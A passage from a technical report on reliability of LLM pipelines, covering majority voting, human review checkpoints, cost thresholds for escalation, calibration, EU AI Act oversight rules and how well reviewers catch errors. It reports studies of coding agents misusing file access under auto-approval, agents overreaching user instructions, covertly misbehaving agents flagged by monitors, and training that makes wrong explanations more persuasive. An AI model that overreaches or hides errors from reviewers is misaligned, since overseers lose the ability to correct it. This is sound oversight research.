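| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
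| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The number of moves doesn't explain where voting fails. GPT-5.2 with voting succeeded in 96% of runs with 288 moves and in none with 255, as one would expect if a single hard step decides the outcome. LEAD did much better than voting where voting collapsed, but Qwen3-235B did worse with LEAD at *n* = 14. The small differences at *n* = 15 for Qwen and *n* = 16 for GPT-5.2 could easily be due to chance.

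Two of LEAD's best results also needed a special setting, because a method that uses disagreement to find hard steps misses those on which the model is consistently wrong. For GPT-5.2 at *n* = 17 and Qwen at *n* = 16, the first round of predictions would often have agreed on the same wrong move, and LEAD would have accepted it without looking ahead. Pushkin and Abbé expected success near zero, so they raised the first round to 70 predictions, drawn from a stored pool, to make disagreement more likely. With this setting, LEAD used about 44 million tokens per solution for GPT-5.2, 21 times as many as voting.

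The errors suggest a simpler remedy. The main mistake was to copy a long run of identical checkers with one missing or one too many, which gave the new row the wrong length. Code that counts the checkers would catch this, just as MAKER's parser checks that all 20 disks are present. Pushkin and Abbé didn't try such a check, but they suggest numbering the checkers or the cells to prevent the mistake.

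### What agreement shows about an answer

Outside puzzles, engineers often use a simpler vote called self-consistency, in which the model answers the whole question several times and the software returns the most common answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small, old models on 198 graduate-level science questions, with 64 replies to each question. Compared with a single reply, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the largest gains exceeded the largest losses.

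Strong agreement didn't reliably mean the answer was right either. On the questions where the replies agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that a wrong answer can win strong agreement only if many replies make the same specific error. In the extreme case, agreement approaches 100% while the majority answer is almost always wrong.

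Thinking mode makes such errors both rarer and more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using eight replies per problem on five benchmarks. If *n* of the replies to a problem are wrong and *nₐ* of those give the particular wrong answer *a*, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong replies match is

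collision = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where the sum runs over all the wrong answers. If three of four wrong replies match, for example, the collision is 6/12, or 50%. Thinking raised the average collision in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on competition mathematics, it went from 29.7% to 48.7%.

Thinking also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the replies were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. A company that turns thinking on should therefore see fewer errors, but when errors remain, more of the replies will agree on the same wrong answer. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by various measures of the model's confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark significantly beat a plain majority vote.

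Agreement between samples still partly predicts whether an answer is correct. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report AUROC values of 0.61 to 0.85 for this prediction, where 0.5 is guessing. They call agreement "graded evidence, not certification". For the five open models they tested, a fixed preference for particular wrong answers on each question was enough to explain nearly all the agreement on wrong answers. Drawing more samples from such a model gives a better estimate of the answer it prefers, which may be wrong.

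#### Single tries and repeated tries in current models

The best current figures come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions that people find easy. It has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, wording order or image layout. The researchers ran every question six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate the chances below.

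| Model | One try is right | At least one of four tries is right | All four tries are right | All 16 tries in a family are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

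The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries in a family had to be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would pass that stricter test 70% of the time. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on the same questions.

That pattern helps consistency but limits what voting can correct. A vote among four replies can't return a right answer that none of them contains, so the third column of the table is an upper limit for voting. For GPT-6.2 Astra, four tries could raise accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose errors vary more from one try to the next, could gain up to 15 points. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-try measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs.

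Changing the question may help more than repeating it. When one of the 12 best models had trouble with a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Meyerson and colleagues likewise suggest rewording the prompt between votes. Switching models may help less, because different models often failed the same question, as 15 of the 18 did in one family.

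These percentages aren't error rates for office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. On text-only families, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the 16-try measure.

#### Voting on a judgement

In the contract task, voting can correct an occasional misreading of the notice period, but it can't restore an amendment that an earlier step left out. If the model receives only the original clause, every reply will give the notice period as 30 days, and voting will select that wrong answer.

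The question about the liability cap may have no right answer for voting to find. In the earlier example, masking raised "approve" from 25% to 62.5% because the schema didn't allow "unclear", the model's most likely answer. If the wrapper samples until one verdict leads by three votes, it will return "approve" more than 92% of the time. Voting makes the verdict nearly constant, even though "unclear" would still be the model's most likely answer if the schema allowed it.

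The wrapper should save the count of each verdict along with the result, because the counts are more informative than the winner alone. A six-to-four split among ten replies shows that the model's verdict depends on chance, which is a reason to send the contract to a person. If all ten replies are identical, the model would probably give the same verdict again, but this doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

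## Where to stop for a person and how the stop works

A split vote, a quotation the software can't find and a "refer" verdict can all lead to a checkpoint, where a person reviews the case. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes such a review as a pause in one action. The software shows a person the context, records the decision and then resumes the action.

### What happens at a checkpoint

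Suppose the company wants to cancel the supplier's contract, and an agent has drafted the email. A checkpoint before sending could work like this:

1. Ordinary code intercepts the call to the email tool, so the email can't leave, whatever the model writes next.
2. The wrapper saves the draft, the version of the contract, the extracted values and the result of every check. The process can then wait for days without losing anything.
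3. The reviewer sees the draft next to the notice clause, the last day to cancel and any failed check.
4. The wrapper records the decision, the reviewer's name, the time and the reason.
5. If the reviewer approves, the wrapper sends exactly the email that the reviewer saw. If not, it goes back to the saved state before the faulty step and discards whatever depended on that step.

The evidence in step 3 determines what kind of error a reviewer can find. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes showing the extracted value with the exact printed text, its place on the page, any conversion the software applied, the confidence score and the results of consistency checks. In one invented example, a bank statement shows a payroll payment as "(480,000.00)", with brackets marking a negative amount. If the record has a positive 480,000,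 a reviewer who sees both can tell that the software read the digits correctly but lost the sign.

Lonkar also wants the evaluation to separate errors the reviewer corrected, errors the reviewer accepted, right values the reviewer changed by mistake, and cases the reviewer passed on. The log shows what the reviewer did but not what the right value was, so someone has to recheck a sample of the decisions.

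An approval applies to one action and one set of facts. If the agent rewrites the email, or a colleague uploads an amendment while the draft is waiting, the wrapper should request approval again. It also shouldn't treat silence as approval. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype that stopped for review between 1.3 and 9.3 times per run on average, depending on the scenario, but a script approved every request. The prototype shows that software can intercept actions and log decisions, but it didn't test human judgement. Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no commonly adopted protocol for these reviews, so for now engineers have to design how the agent pauses, what the reviewer sees and what is recorded.

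### What triggers a checkpoint

Luo and Leon-Garcia distinguish three triggers. The examples and weaknesses in the table apply them to the contract task.

| Trigger | Contract example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Every cancellation email needs approval | It misses situations that nobody foresaw |
| Requested by the model | The model returns "refer" for the liability cap | The model has to recognise its own doubt |
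| Raised by the surrounding system | Five contracts in a row fail the quotation check, or spending passes a limit | Someone has to define what counts as unusual |

Fixed triggers are the most reliable because ordinary code can enforce them. The surrounding system can also react to a sequence of actions, since reading a customer database may be harmless but reading it and then writing to an outsider could leak data.

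Many problems don't need a person. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, the software can also allow an action, block it, or change it first, for instance by removing confidential details. If company policy forbids an action, blocking it makes more sense than asking a reviewer to refuse it every time.

### Where to put checkpoints

A checkpoint belongs before any action that the company can't undo. A wrong notice period does no harm while it is in a draft record, but a cancellation email may end the contract. A review just before that email can also catch mistakes from earlier steps, if the reviewer sees the clause as well as the draft.

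Disagreement between checks is another good reason to stop, and so is a check that abstains. In the final test of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' number checker, more than a third of the claims it left uncertified were untraceable, so a person reviewing those claims would often find a real problem.

Questions of value need a person for a different reason: no check can settle them. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides a research system's work into questions of value and questions a check can settle. The system takes an open question in machine-learning theory and tries to turn it into a theorem with a proof. It first surveys the literature, picks several lines of attack, develops ideas and writes one of them up as an exact statement. After each stage, a human expert can approve the result, edit it or ask for another.

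The statement then becomes a fixed contract for the proof. Separate reviewer agents check the proof's outline, its overall logic and each step against the statement. No agent reviews its own work, but in the published runs the reviewers used the same model as the agents that wrote the proof. Zhang and colleagues explain that choosing what to prove requires "open-ended judgments about research value", while a fixed statement gives the model reviewers explicit criteria. If a reviewer rejects something, VALG returns to the smallest stage that can repair it, and moves further back only when that stage has used up its retries.

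Putting the human decisions first also helps. The branches that produced a theorem took 8 to 91 hours, so an expert who rejects a pointless question at the start can save days of computing. VALG fully solved two of nine subproblems taken from open-problem papers and made partial progress on the other seven, but these results don't measure how much the human checkpoints contributed. VALG also has an autopilot mode that approves the checkpoints by default, and in that mode no expert judges whether the question is worth asking.

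In the contract task, a lawyer could similarly set the rule for liability caps before the run and then see only the proposed exceptions.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *e* be the chance that a record is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong record goes through, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *c* the cost of a review. Then

expected cost without review = *e* × *L*

expected cost with review = *c* + *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

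The review is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or *e* > *c* / (*d* × *L*)

If a review costs $6, an error costs $500 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the threshold is 6 / (0.8 × 500) = 1.5%. At a 1.5% chance of error, reviewing and skipping the review both have an expected cost of $7.50. At 5%, skipping has an expected cost of $25 and reviewing has an expected cost of $11. The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

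| Assumption changed | Review if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| The reviewer catches only 40% of errors | 3.0% |
| An error costs $5,000 | 0.15% |
| An error costs $50 | 15% |
| A review costs $60 | 15% |

The formula accounts for two of the placement rules. An act that nobody can undo usually has a large *L*, and disagreement between checks is a sign of a large *e*. But the formula doesn't help with questions of value, because *e* is undefined until someone decides what counts as a right answer.

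DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler rule by assuming that escalating a case prevents any loss from error. The software should then act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*/*L*. In the example this is 98.8%, so a review would be worthwhile above a 1.2% chance of error. Lonkar's version allows for errors that remain after review, with *r* as the chance that a reviewed value is still wrong:

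*e* > *r* + *c* / *L*

If the reviewer misses some errors but introduces none, then *r* = *e* × (1 − *d*), and this becomes the rule above. But reviewers can also introduce errors. If this reviewer did so in 1% of the correct records, and each error cost the same $500, the threshold would rise from 1.5% to 2.7%.

The catch rate *d* isn't fixed either. Luo and Leon-Garcia warn that frequent or rushed approval requests can make reviews worse. A lower threshold sends more records to the reviewer, which may lower *d* and make each review less worthwhile. Lonkar therefore adds a limit on the reviewer's workload and a maximum error rate for each critical field. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the system isn't ready to process records without a person.

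### Getting a usable chance of error

To apply this rule, the wrapper needs an estimate of *e* precise enough to distinguish 1% from 2%. The estimate usually comes from a confidence score, which has to be calibrated, so that about 98% of the records with a score of 98% are right. If a record has a 5% chance of error but its score implies 1%, the wrapper skips a review that would have lowered the expected cost from $25 to $11. Scores that are too low lead to needless reviews, which also waste money.

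Models' estimates of their own chances of success are often poorly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3%. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary work, because selecting problems by the model's own estimate favours those it overestimates.

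Agents on long tasks are overconfident too. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through a task reported an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate. High confidence early in a run is therefore a poor reason to skip a later checkpoint.

The scores are more useful for ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence can help rank cases but needs recalibration before it is used as a probability. Khaitan and colleagues' model also tended to give higher estimates to the problems it later settled. A company can recalibrate by labelling a sample of finished records, grouping them by score and using each group's measured error rate.

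*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, instead trains a separate model to estimate whether an output is right, using signals such as token probabilities and stated confidence. A threshold based on the costs of errors and reviews then determines which outputs go to a person. This can work only if the signals vary with correctness, and in Qi and colleagues' study the token probabilities of JSON verdicts hardly varied with it.

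Calibration at such low error rates takes many labels. If *n* independent records contain no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate, as Lonkar shows, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A company would need 199 error-free records to show that a group's error rate is below 1.5%, and about 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Contracts written from the same template aren't independent, so the real numbers are higher. The labels also have to be more accurate than those from an ordinary review that misses a fifth of the errors.

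Even a well-chosen threshold lets confident errors through. For this reason, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of model judges that hand off their doubtful verdicts, counts errors among verdicts with a probability of at least 0.9. The wrapper should therefore also send a few randomly chosen high-confidence records to a person. These checks would help reveal when a new model or a new kind of contract has made the old calibration wrong.

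The score also has to cover everything the wrapper is about to accept, since a whole record is more likely to contain an error than any one of its fields. For agents, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target at each step as the chance that the whole task will succeed, because several next actions may be acceptable. In the contract task, a score for each field can show the reviewer where to look, but the decision to send the email needs a score that covers everything the email relies on.

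#### Leaving the decision to the model

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models can decide when to escalate. Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or hand the case to a person. The prompt usually included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases. The threshold at which a model escalated half the time was an accuracy of about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so often that its fitted threshold was above 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

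If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the choice with the lower expected cost in 64.7% of cases with minimal reasoning and no cost information, and in 87.1% with more reasoning and the cost ratio in the prompt. After training on worked examples, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time when the prompt stated the accuracy. When the prompt left it out, the model made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

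The wrapper should compare a number with a threshold, since that takes one line of code. Estimating the accuracy is the hard part, and training the model to follow the rule didn't solve it.

### Before, during or after a run

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how people experience these stops. They analysed 73,093 first-person Reddit posts and comments about using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. A language model labelled what each user cared about, such as cost or control, and whether the agent had met that concern. The agent had met the user's concern in 67.7% of posts about how well a task went, but in only 29.4% of posts about the work of supervising it.

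Users who described oversight as working well had usually set limits before the run or reviewed the results afterwards. One user kept a single rule, "nothing sends without a human." Most complaints were about questions during a run. One user kept getting permission prompts for steps they had already authorised. Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared.

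The comparison between checks at different times rests on much less evidence than the size of the study suggests. One researcher read 40 excerpts about reviewing the agent and discussed that reading with the rest of the team. The posts are also by early adopters, and they describe how supervision felt, not how many errors it caught, so a question that annoys users may still stop the agent from sending a wrong email.

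*When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes checking only at the end as the dominant approach in agents of that time. This works for a summary, which the reader can reject, but an agent may already have sent a cancellation before anyone checks. Checking only at the end can also waste work, since most of the errors behind the failed runs in Wang and colleagues' study came early.

For the contract task, the company could set the rule on liability caps before the run, require approval just before the email goes out, and keep a record to read afterwards. A question during the run, such as which of two signed versions is in force, is worth the interruption if the answer affects much of the remaining work.

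Ma and colleagues recommend that an approval remain valid within the scope the user gave it, and that approval requests arrive through the channel the user already uses. A lasting approval needs precise limits. For example, a manager might allow reminder emails to one supplier's listed address until Friday. Code could check each email against those terms, and a cancellation would still need its own approval.

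### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include those for certain uses in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure. Reviewing ordinary supplier contracts probably falls outside these categories, but screening job applicants doesn't. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

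- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The article doesn't require a checkpoint before every decision. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

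Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a human overseer must catch.

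## How well human reviewers catch errors

Like the other checks in the wrapper, a human reviewer can accept a wrong output or reject a right one. The cost example in the previous section assumed that the reviewer catches 80% of errors. Measured rates are often lower and depend heavily on what the reviewer sees.

Reviewers catch fewer errors because of automation bias (the over-reliance that Article 14 warns about) and approval fatigue. Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many requests that they approve them without reading. A lighter workload should reduce it, but automation bias can mislead even a rested expert who has only one case to review.

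### Automation bias among physicians

The best recent trials come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

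For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the errors probably lowered scores on those cases by more than these averages suggest.

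Both groups had access to advice, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in an earlier simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level, while correct advice made a correct decision far more likely.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were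 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the study doesn't measure how well any real product works.

These results may not apply to fields such as the notice period, which a lawyer can check against the clause. They are more relevant to the liability cap, which, like a diagnosis, nobody can simply look up.

### Approval fatigue and uninformative prompts

People who use agents often admit they don't read approval requests carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users reported doing so, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A wrapper therefore shouldn't stop requesting approval just because a user has approved many requests in a row.

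Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had misused access to files or could be made to do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the software approved actions automatically, typically because the user had switched on "YOLO mode" to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code is in that script.

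Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm and the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses. The counts can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because people rarely file a report when a reviewer stops a bad command. The reports do show that a checkpoint can exist in the software while nobody reviews anything.

Asking reviewers for approval less often doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to review every action let through about 40% of the seven. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They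 saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went through.

The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and people approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so people also seem to have trouble recognising actions they should refuse.

### Do the model's explanations help?

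Reviewers often see the model's reasons next to its answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether such reasons help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They used 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Nineteen students each judged eight answers with the model's explanation and eight without it. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference, about four verdicts out of 152, could easily be chance, but the result makes a large benefit unlikely.

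For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as raters. They sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. Their score is the average share of correct verdicts once the rater sees the explanation:

*v* = (*v₁* + *v₂* + *v₃* + *v₄*) / 4

As with balanced accuracy, a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5.

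More accurate models didn't write more useful explanations by this measure, and their explanations often ranked among the least useful. Training on human preferences could also make errors harder to see. Raters judged one small model's answers to school mathematics problems before and after reading its explanations. Of the wrong answers they had accepted at first, they caught 71.7% after reading the explanations when the model hadn't had this training, but only 60.2% when it had. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made explanations of wrong answers more convincing.

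Rewriting the explanations as numbered steps or in simpler language had mixed results, and making uncertain answers sound less confident barely helped. Two methods that added new information worked better:

- For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers to the same problem and rewrote the explanation to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083.
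- For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten explanation marked the doubtful ones. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086.

Nobody tested either method on people, and the model raters agreed only moderately with the students (kappa about 0.5). The results still favour showing a contract reviewer the failed checks and split votes rather than a longer rationale.

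### Showing consequences instead of commands

Most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested alternatives in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer needs to know what went into the file.

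Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four screens. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests refused | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
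| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed the user's restriction, noted that the file came from raw invoice rows, and linked that note to the events in the log. It didn't indicate whether the request broke the rules. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence added 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7, so this further gain may not be real. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either screen.

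In the previous section's example, a review costs $6 and an error costs $500. If reviewers catch 45% of errors, review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2.7%. If they catch 75.8%, that threshold falls to 1.6%. However, the reviewer depends on the software that finds the consequence. In a separate test, the software missed about 11% of 120 violations, and a reviewer who relied on its summary would have had little chance of noticing the ones it missed.

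Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on files while the filesystem holds back every change until the user has reviewed the result. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold, so the user could reject them, but might not. The method suits edits to a contract record, but not irreversible actions such as sending a cancellation email.

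### Asking for an independent answer first

If seeing the model's answer biases reviewers, the wrapper can ask for their own answer first. Jarmak (2026) recommends this in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, based mainly on a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants. They tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. These reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, and explanations didn't reduce it. Participants rated the most effective methods worst, and the benefit went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

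An independent answer also takes more work than a check, because the lawyer has to repeat what the model did. Asking for one makes most sense for the liability cap and a small random sample of the other fields. For the rest, Jarmak suggests replacing "Have you reviewed this?" with a question that requires evidence. A contract reviewer might have to name the clause that sets the notice period and any amendment that changes it.

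A tight deadline could undo the benefit. Jarmak cites a pathology study in which time pressure made the errors from automation bias more severe, though not more frequent.

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to warn the reviewer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 physicians with AI training evaluate six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged across three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

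The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. If all three models make the same error, the physician sees a wrong answer with a green light.

### Limiting the number of reviews

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, recommends a maximum review load for each person, level of risk and period. If the queue exceeds that maximum, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The framework doesn't propose a number or report a test of the idea.

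A company shouldn't base the cap on its reviewers' current speed. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took about twice as long with either of the two fullest screens as with the plain prompt. Someone who handles 200 plain prompts in an hour might handle only 100 if each came with the evidence needed to judge it.

With a cap, the company must also choose which cases people see. The best evidence for selective review comes from a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues, which Jarmak describes. The study tested agents that misbehaved covertly. When 1% of harmless cases raised a false alarm, sending people only the cases that a monitor had flagged raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with spreading their attention over everything. That rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions, so the cap has to allow for them.

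### Planting known errors

A company can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by putting errors into their queue:

1. Someone takes finished contract records with known correct values and changes one value in each, for example by replacing an amended notice period with the original one.
2. The wrapper mixes these records into the normal queue without marking them.
3. If a reviewer approves one, the wrapper intercepts it before anything acts on it.
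4. The company divides the number caught by the number planted.

If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. With 80 of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%. The catch rate *d* also gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed:

errors missed = errors found / *d* − errors found

If reviewers found 24 real errors in a month, a catch rate of 80% on planted errors implies that they missed about 6, while a rate of 56% implies about 19. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so it is better to plant errors the model actually made than invented ones. Reid and colleagues also suggest taking past cases, establishing the right answers with plenty of time, and comparing them with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

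In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose using such tests to decide whether an agent really works under human approval. They also look at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, they class the agent as more autonomous, even if its settings require approval.

Reviewers may approve records quickly because they are careless, or because the model's records are correct and easy to check. Planted errors help to distinguish the two. Neither Hsu and colleagues nor Reid and colleagues report how much such tests improve detection, so planted errors can measure review but have not yet been shown to improve it.

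### When a person and a model do better together

Adding a person doesn't always improve on the model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 50 physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that wasn't significant. Yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

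Later results are more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians had AI training or worked with the model collaboratively. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that physicians weren't copying its text wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

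Improving on an unaided person is also easier than improving on both the person and the model. For a reviewer to improve on the model, the errors caught have to outnumber the right answers spoiled. With *e* for the model's error rate, *d* for the share of errors the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* for the share of right answers the reviewer wrongly rejects, the condition is

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, or *e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

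With the best screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers caught 75.8% of bad requests and refused 14.2% of good ones, so review reduced wrong decisions only if more than about 16% of requests were bad. If approving a bad request does ten times as much harm as refusing a good one, the threshold falls to about 1.8%. Human review therefore makes most sense when approving a bad request does much more harm than refusing a good one, or when the model is often wrong.

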